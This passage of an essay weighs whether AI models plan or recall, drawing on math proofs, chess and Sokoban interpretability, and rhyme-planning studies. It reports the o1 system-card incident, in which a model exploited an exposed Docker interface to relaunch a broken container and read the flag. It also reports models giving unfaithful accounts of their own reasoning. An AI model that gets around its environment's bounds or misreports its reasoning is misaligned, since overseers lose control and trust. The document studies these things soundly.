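| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Some of the errors look like misplaced retrieval. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a related paper, even though the problem specified different data. Opus made this mistake only when it could search the web, so it had apparently copied the data from a page it had just read rather than recalled it from training.

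GPT-6 Astra solved both problems. With web search, it missed only one of the 50. That problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Its score without web search shows that it remembered a good deal, because many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from papers that it could not look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. A correct answer could therefore combine recalled formulas with a calculation that nobody had published.

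Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers couldn't rule out that an answer had leaked into a model's training data. But leaks can't explain the whole result, because on several problems the researchers first marked Astra wrong, then found that the expert's solution contained an error and Astra's answer was right. A model that had learned the expert's answer would have repeated the error.

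These results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of Cunningham's claim about long tasks, since each problem would have taken an expert hours. He could answer that the parts were all common. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. On that reading, the theory is consistent with the results, but it no longer rules out a model doing a day of expert work on a question that nobody had answered in print.

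### Answers that were already in the literature

In mathematics, it is easier to tell recall from discovery, because mathematicians usually know whether anyone has already solved a problem, though they can be wrong.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, objected that the announcement badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted his post. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions.

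Finding these papers was useful because Bloom had missed them, but it was still retrieval. The episode shows that an observer's surprise is weak evidence of improvisation. An experimenter who gives a rat a new lever knows what the rat has encountered before, but nobody knows this about a language model, because its training text is too large for anyone to read and its tools can find more.

One remedy is to use problems whose solutions nobody has put online. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute such problems from their own solved research and experts referee the models' proofs. In the second round, which used models available in May 2026, seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one of four AI systems. Tao cites this project because most other evidence about AI and mathematics lacks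 controls. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts a result took or how much related work was already in print.

### Answers that nobody had

A second remedy is to look at problems that the whole profession had failed to solve. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully chosen grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In April 2026, Bloom included the problem in a list of the ten best on his site. A month later, an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture false by constructing arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

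The model can't have recalled its whole disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because no one had disproved the conjecture before. But the mathematics it used was largely familiar, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Bloom describes the construction as a natural but far from trivial generalization of Erdős's grid. The construction replaces that grid with one built from more exotic number systems, whose existence follows from theorems that number theorists have used for decades.

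Bloom explains why people had missed it. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem and try to refute a conjecture that Erdős believed. She would also have had to think other number systems worth exploring, and to know enough of a specialized branch of number theory to see that existing results would complete the refutation. Few people would meet all these conditions. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

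The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He added that he wasn't claiming it had happened that way.

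The next large result concerned a more central problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version in which we estimate the number of primes up to n by pretending that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never off by much more than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had expected any such proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

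Then on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yates (2026) remarks in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that every living mathematician had grown up with the problem unsolved. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on his own proof, but his 940-page draft did not appear until November 20, and readers soon reported problems in it. So Claude had no finished proof to recall in this case either.

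It is less clear whether this proof recombines known ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes combining two very different ideas, one of them "new and shocking". The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier, related problem. Stepanov's method depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at the same point. This has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because it would require something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced the counting with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

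The mathematical discovery here lay largely in finding the missing ingredient for Stepanov's argument. Nobody had known what would work, or whether anything could. One could still describe this as filling in a template, but it was much harder than the trivial task of putting a new port number into a familiar command.

Alpöge also did part of the work. He writes that he chose the ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have managed without such guidance. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have required human expertise. The proof is therefore better evidence of what Claude can do with an expert's direction than of how it would choose a direction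 itself. The unit distance result, which Gowers describes, is more useful here because the model had no human help once it had the problem.

Specialists don't yet understand the Riemann proof well enough to say how much of it is new. Those Quanta Magazine consulted couldn't make sense of Alpöge's outline. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein has begun a readable guide that includes a census of the published results the proof uses. The census won't show by itself how much of the proof is new, because a proof can use hundreds of published results and still contain a new idea.

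### What known techniques leave to be done

Mathematicians mostly agree that models build on human work. Gowers notes that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he doesn't think any human should get credit for the solution. Tao argues more broadly that the success of AI in mathematics depends on the theories that people have spent centuries building and tidying up, because the models learn from these theories.

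A result can draw on learned techniques and still have to be worked out. Suppose a mathematician knows 1,000 techniques and a proof takes 20 steps, each using one technique. There are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶. Even if a great many of the sequences worked, something would have to guide the choice.

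Learned habits could guide the model's improvisation. It may have learned which techniques tend to follow which, and that would greatly narrow its choices. In the unit distance problem, though, human habits seem to have led people away from the successful approach. Bloom mentions remarks by two of his co-authors, Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman, on how someone might have started on that approach and then dismissed it as hopeless. A model that only followed the most common approach in the literature would probably have tried to prove the conjecture, as most people did. The model may have learned more general habits, possibly from the same literature, such as trying both to prove and to disprove a conjecture.

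Trial and error could also guide the choice. A model can start many arguments, check each one and drop those that fail, much as the charger robot tried every corridor. Gowers had something like this in mind when he imagined a computer getting lucky. But when the arguments are long, the model needs a way to tell which unfinished ones are worth continuing, and this begins to resemble looking ahead.

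The unit distance proof contains a small sign of such a judgment. The model built its number systems using the number three, although Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues point out that the corresponding construction with two is simpler to write down. They aren't sure why it did so, but its written reasoning includes a line about "nuisances" that might arise with two and disappear with three. If that line reflects the real reason, the model compared two routes and avoided the one where it expected trouble. It would then have chosen means by their likely results, even though it had learned both routes from people and its choice turned out to be unnecessarily complicated.

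Papineau holds that nonhuman animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before. By that standard, these proofs look more like human means-end thinking, because they use old number theory for a new end. Still, a system might hit on an untried means without having worked out that it would succeed.

Current agents also seem weaker at one kind of flexibility that researchers need. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a related one that is easier and just as interesting. This changes the goal as well as the method. Chandra and colleagues find that agents don't do this well, though they base this on experience and conversation, not measurement. A model could be excellent at finding new ways to reach a goal that someone else has set and still be poor at recognizing when to pursue a different one.

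### The server that would not start

Proofs are an unusual kind of obstacle because nothing in the world changes while the model works. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which reports safety tests of o1-preview and a related model, documents a more ordinary case of getting around an obstacle.

The testers had given o1-preview a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to break into a program on another machine and read a secret text called the flag. Because of a bug in the testers' setup, the target never started. When the model couldn't connect to it, it scanned the network to look for a fault. It found a control interface that the testers had mistakenly left open for Docker, the software that ran the exercises in separate compartments called containers. Through it, the model listed the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to find out why it wouldn't start. When that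 failed, it launched a new copy with an instruction to print the flag, and read the flag from the log.

When one route to its goal was blocked, the model found another, which is the pattern James described. It is very unlikely to have recalled the whole solution, because the exercise was broken by accident and nobody had written instructions for working around the fault.

However, each step has plenty of precedents. Security testers routinely scan a network when they can't connect, published guides explain how to exploit an open Docker interface, and most such exercises end with printing the flag. So the model might have reached the flag by taking, at each point, the step a security tester would usually take next. It might also have launched the new copy of the container because it saw that the copy would contain the same flag.

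Changing the exercise could help separate these explanations. Suppose every new copy of the container generated a fresh flag, only the original flag counted, and the model could learn both facts from files it had already read. Launching a copy would then be useless. A model that chose the step for its result should look for another way to get the original flag, while one following the usual sequence would probably launch the copy anyway and report the wrong flag. One such trial could still mislead, since the model might have learned a rule about fresh flags from another exercise. The testers would need many different changes, in combinations that hacking guides were unlikely to have covered.

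## Do trained networks plan internally or recall?

An engineer can tell the two charger robots apart by looking inside them, because only one contains a map and a destination, while the other has eight rows. This is much harder with a model like o1-preview, which got around a broken hacking exercise using steps that a security tester might take out of habit. Nothing in a neural network is labeled "map" or "destination". The network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new activations from the previous layer's. Researchers have two main ways to find out what these numbers do.

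### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small program that estimates a particular quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a network steers the charger robot. A researcher records the network's activations at the start of thousands of trips, along with the corridor the robot ends up using on each. She trains a probe to predict the corridor from the activations, then tests it on new trips. If it predicts the corridor well, the activations contain information about where the robot will go.

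A high probe score can mislead a researcher in two ways. First, the probe may have worked out the route itself from a copy of the camera's data inside the network, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes that read the raw input or a network with random weights. Second, the probe may be reading information that the network doesn't use, or that has nothing to do with planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a probe could predict the future output of a network that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

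A researcher can change the network's activations to test whether it uses the information. If she replaces the pattern for the middle corridor with the pattern for the south one, and the robot goes south, that pattern helps to control the route. This doesn't prove planning, because rewriting a row of the lookup table would also redirect the robot. The evidence would be better if altering a pattern that represents a later step or result changed the earlier steps.

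### Chess without a search program

Chess has far too many positions to memorize, and strong chess programs usually search through possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. They took the positions from 10 million human games and used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one computer about 24 years to calculate. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce the estimates. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a program then plays the move with the highest estimate.

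The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about one bit for every 16 of the Stockfish estimates it was trained on, so it can't be a lookup table of them.

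Stockfish did the searching beforehand, much as the planning program did before someone copied its choices into the charger robot's table. The network may have learned a compact approximation of the results without learning to search, so we can't conclude that it plans.

One of the network's weaknesses fits this explanation. The training data gave a value of 100% to every move after which Stockfish had found a forced checkmate, so the network couldn't tell a win in three moves from a win in five. It also had no record of its own earlier moves. It could begin one winning line, switch to another on the next turn, and end up failing to win, whereas a player who had worked out a checkmate would normally carry it out. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions.

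On the other hand, depth helped when the number of weights stayed the same. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of a set of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80%. Looking ahead takes several steps in a row, and each layer can build on the results of the one before. But many other computations also take several steps, so this is only a hint that the networks look ahead.

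### Looking ahead inside Leela

Stronger evidence comes from another chess network, Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program it normally works with. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for the easier ones. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

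In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though the rook won't move there until two turns later.

This is possible to test because Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position with a small change, such as an extra piece. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used a method called activation patching, running Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

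In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square with the altered piece, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one link, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe they trained to predict the third move was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

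These findings meet the stricter standard for an intervention, because information about a later move affects the choice of an earlier one. Leela was also trained on a search program's choices, so such training can evidently produce some look-ahead in the network itself. But the researchers selected hard puzzles that Leela solved, and they tested only one line of play in each. Comparing several lines would be closer to what people usually mean by planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

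A network can also look ahead and then not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer, but Leela finally played something else. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves, such as those that protect the king, over aggressive ones. In a separate set of puzzles, 57% of those where Leela found the right move at a middle layer but didn't play it involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it got right. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safety, Leela played the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles where it had dropped the right move.

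This is similar to the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever until experimenters inactivated part of their cortex. Leela had computed a good move, but a general preference that usually works well overrode it. So evidence that a network can plan doesn't show that planning produced a particular action.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest case of a trained network that plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a world model or a search procedure. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, keeping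 some activations from one move to the next.

The researchers guessed that the agent would represent its plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe read only that square's activations and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

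The researchers could also watch the paths develop, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some levels, a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves. The agent was apparently using the extra time to improve its plan.

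To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added patterns from random probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

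| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe's patterns | Agent's own route, random patterns | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar agent plans. The agent's network has separate sets of activations for up, down, left and right. A high value at a square in the "right" set means a box there will go right. Small groups of weights extend each path by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can replace it. Stronger paths also suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

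The researchers tested this by erasing what the network had carried over from the previous move. Erasing it from the 59 sets that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. They also took an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards and multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent could then keep a longer path stable, and it solved a 40-by-40 level.

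This counts as online means-end computation. The weights encode what a push does to a box's position, and the network uses them to find a series of pushes that gets the box to a target. Trial and error produced a planner in this network but a lookup table in the robot that tried every action in every situation and kept the best, so we can't tell from the training method which of the two a system will contain.

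The Sokoban agent is a favorable case for planning, however. Its network has the same layout as the board and applies the same weights at every square, which suits a search for paths. Bush and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

### Othello and the bag of rules

Othello-GPT, another well-studied network, seems to work very differently. It is a transformer with 25 million weights, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, and nobody showed it a board or told it the rules. More than 99% of its predictions are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research showing that simple probes can read the state of each square (mine, yours or empty) from the network's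 activations with more than 99% accuracy. Changing those activations changes the moves that the network predicts, so it uses this information about the board.

Othello-GPT seems to keep track of an Othello game with a great many narrow rules, whereas a person would apply one general procedure to every move, flipping each line of pieces that the move traps. One of its neurons, a small unit within a layer, roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

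Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In one layer, short decision trees, which are lists of yes-or-no questions about the board, accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the center, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe, but the network evidently has other ways to reach the same prediction. Some of its mechanisms track how pieces change sides over several moves, and these aren't narrow rules.

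The network may have learned these rules because of its structure. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board. A transformer can't do this, because each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, even when it draws on earlier moves. By the time it has fully computed the last position, it is too late to use that result to compute the current one. The network is also very large for such a simple game, so it has room for many separate rules.

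Othello-GPT provides little evidence about planning, because its task is to list legal moves, without ranking them. But it shows that a network can have a usable world model made up of rules for particular squares. Finding a world model in a system therefore doesn't establish that the system has a compact, general understanding of how its world works.

### Choosing the rhyme first

In the games, researchers know the network's goal and what a good plan looks like. With language models, they have to find tasks in which planning would leave a recognizable trace, and the best known is writing rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to distinguish two ways of writing the next one. A model could improvise, picking each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, picking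 a rhyme such as "rabbit" beforehand and choosing the other words so that the line can end with it.

In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned in this sense. The researchers used a second network to split the model's activations into features, each of which tends to be active for one concept. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

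When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for an unrelated word, the model usually built a new line around that word. For example, one poem began with the silver moon's gentle light, and without intervention the model ended the second line in "night". When they added the "green" feature, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" instead. In tests of two added words across 25 poems, the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

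Most importantly, the "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. So one state, active before the line began, affected both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. That state played much the same role as the destination entry in the planning robot.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to write something earlier that makes the word fit. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the capital of Texas. It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may later cause it to write "Austin". But if it would have written "is" before "Austin" even without that representation, it hasn't planned.

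Researchers tested for planning on a very small scale with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They compared five sizes of the Qwen-3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All of them usually wrote "a" when it was right, but only the largest reliably wrote "an" when that was right. The two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word in cases a model had got right, it became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases it had got wrong, even the models with 4 and 8 billion weights improved a great deal. These models seem to have had a rudimentary planning mechanism that was often too weak.

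The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme before the end of the line, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

Other studies disagree about when planning appears. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. For the Gemma-3 models, the probes' advantage at the line break over the next position rose from 0.11 in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 0.38 in the largest (27 billion). This shows that larger models have more information about the rhyme there, but not that they use it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used simpler interventions and reported implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), by contrast, small models apparently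 improvised. In 8,640 lines, intervening at the line break never affected the rhyme, although the same interventions did affect it just before the rhyming word.

Part of this disagreement is probably about method, since a failed intervention may have missed the relevant activity. But most of the evidence suggests that planning becomes more common as models grow. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind current models, so a two-billion-weight model's failure to plan is weak evidence of what the best models do.

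Even a model that plans uses stored items for some steps. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two sets of features at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works like an entry in a lookup table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The same entry is active when the model predicts the end of a measurement in an astronomical table or the year of a journal volume. The model has memorized the sum of the digits, but it still has to work out that a sum is needed and combine the result with other information.

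### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a task closer to the charger robot's than choosing rhymes or articles is. The model received a text grid of walls and open squares and had to move to a goal one step at a time. It could write out its reasoning before each step. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with no loops.

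The model chose an optimal move every time on open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in the mazes. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated the grids, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. A model that had memorized particular layouts, or that had a bias toward moving right, should have done worse on some of the altered grids.

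When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It also reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

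Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned routine interfered with pursuing the goal, like the safe habits that overrode Leela's look-ahead. It rarely kept the model from the goal, which the model still reached in 98.9% of the grids with a key and no door.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their real positions, but they were much less reliable about walls. An average of 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That is plausible, but with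 only four possible moves, some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so it must have had information that the probes missed.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. This comparison favors the probe, because real paths often continue in the same direction for several squares, and a probe could learn that pattern without detecting any plan.

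The interventions were less successful than those in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map and the plan, did not change its moves. The study shows that GPT-OSS-20B has information about the grid and its coming moves, but leaves open whether the model uses the decoded plan to choose them.

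### A table of shallow circuits

A compromise based on the mixture of lookup and computation in these networks appeared in March 2026. It describes a language model as a giant lookup table of circuits rather than answers. Each circuit is a small part of the network that carries out a short computation. A very large model might contain up to a quadrillion of them, many sharing the same weights. Each circuit is shallow because the network has a limited number of layers and can't loop while it produces a token. But circuits can use each other's results and correct each other's errors.

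This view is meant to explain why models can be so capable without relentlessly pursuing goals. If a model chooses its circuits by a quick test of which ones suit the problem, it should tend to try one familiar strategy after another and make little use of earlier failures. Any misbehavior should also be opportunistic rather than part of a long-term plan. A more speculative claim is that developers could make a model safe by finding its harmful circuits and removing them one at a time.

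Critics object that human thoughts may also come from crude mechanisms, yet people still plan by combining many thoughts. They point out that later steps in a model can use the activations from earlier ones, which hold far more information than the single token each step produces, so the model isn't limited to passing a few bits from one step to the next. It is unclear what it would mean to call a circuit that adds two digits safe or harmful. And shallow parts can make up a system that does almost anything, just as simple logic gates make up a computer.

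The last objection is the most serious, and the Sokoban agent illustrates it. The weights that extend a path by one square are a very shallow mechanism, and none of them contains a plan. The agent plans by applying them repeatedly, each time to the previous result. Whether a system plans depends more on how many steps it can take in a row than on how complicated each step is. So the shallow-circuits view may be right about a network's parts but wrong that the whole system doesn't plan.

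### Reasoning in writing

A language model produces each token with a fixed number of layers, but it can take many more steps by writing, because it can read what it has written and continue from there. Suppose a model in a maze writes that going right leads to a dead end and going down leads around the wall to the goal, so it should go down. If its move depends on those sentences, it has predicted the results of two actions and chosen the one that achieves its goal. This is online means-end computation, even though part of it takes place outside the network.

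As in Papineau's haircut example, the model may have learned every step beforehand and still work out how to combine them. But it might also have selected its move before it wrote anything, and then produced sentences that made the move look reasonable. It could also have learned to write phrases such as "wait, that won't work" from human writing, without checking anything. Whether written reasoning counts as planning therefore depends on whether the text affects the answer.

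The maze study contains some evidence that GPT-OSS-20B often settled on its next move while writing its reasoning. After the model had written it, the probe's accuracy for the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, while information about the map and later moves became harder to read. The model's probabilities for its possible moves also became so one-sided that the researchers couldn't use them to measure its uncertainty. The gains that o1-preview made over GPT-4 on disguised block puzzles also suggest that models plan while writing their reasoning, though these two models differed in their training as well.

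A model's description of its own reasoning can also be false. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model's features had computed the sum differently. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. The example is therefore better evidence that models lack insight into their own workings than that reasoning written before an answer has no effect on it.

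In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. This reasoning may still have helped produce the answers, but it left out the main influence on them.

Researchers can test more directly whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing that text. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then let the models answer. The answers often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, as we should expect if models rely on written reasoning mainly when they need it. A model that can answer an easy question in one step doesn't need the text, but a maze with 40 turns may require more steps in a row than the network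 has layers. To get through such a maze, the model must carry intermediate results from one token to the next, usually in the words but possibly in the activations behind them, which it can use when processing later tokens.

The same method could settle particular cases, such as that of the model that found a backup using port 8080 and started its own program on another port. If the model had first written that stopping the process would interrupt the backup, a researcher could change this sentence to describe the process as a leftover that nobody needed. If the model then stopped the process, what it had written about the backup had influenced its choice. If it still used another port, the researcher would have to look for the reason inside the network, or in a habit of leaving other people's processes alone.

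## If a language model retrieves its routines, can it still want something?

People often pursue what they want by retrieving routines they already know. A traveler who finds the bridge closed may take a detour she has driven a hundred times, and nobody doubts that she wants to get home. So if researchers found that the model had learned every step of its work on port 8080 from its training text, that alone might not show that it never wanted the program to start. Philosophers who have asked whether language models have desires disagree about how much retrieval matters.

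### The memorization challenge

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think a system needs both in order to have beliefs and desires.

The memorization challenge is an objection to the claim that models represent the world. It holds that a model stores answers to a huge number of questions, adapts them to new prompts with shallow rules of thumb, and never reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the force of this objection depends on what representation requires. If a state represents something just by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, then a memorized answer can represent things too. If representation also requires reasoning, memorization might rule it out.

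They then argue, with two examples, that networks do more than memorize. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it got the new sums right too. It had learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle and adds them as rotations, and it then discarded what it had memorized. The second example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello games. A game can open with any of four moves, and researchers left every game with one of these openings out of the training data. The network did just as well on those games as on the others.

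These experiments refute the claim that networks can only memorize. They are weaker evidence about how a commercial model produced a particular answer, because both networks were small, had a single task and learned from data that the researchers controlled. Showing that a model does or doesn't rely on memorization also wouldn't show whether it wants anything. A network can add by a general method without wanting anything, and the traveler takes her memorized detour because she wants to get home.

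### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein use Stalnaker's definition of desire, which requires a disposition to act. One objection is that a model that only produces text cannot act. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing could still have desires.

Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and revise the plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe them as trying to give the user what she asked for.

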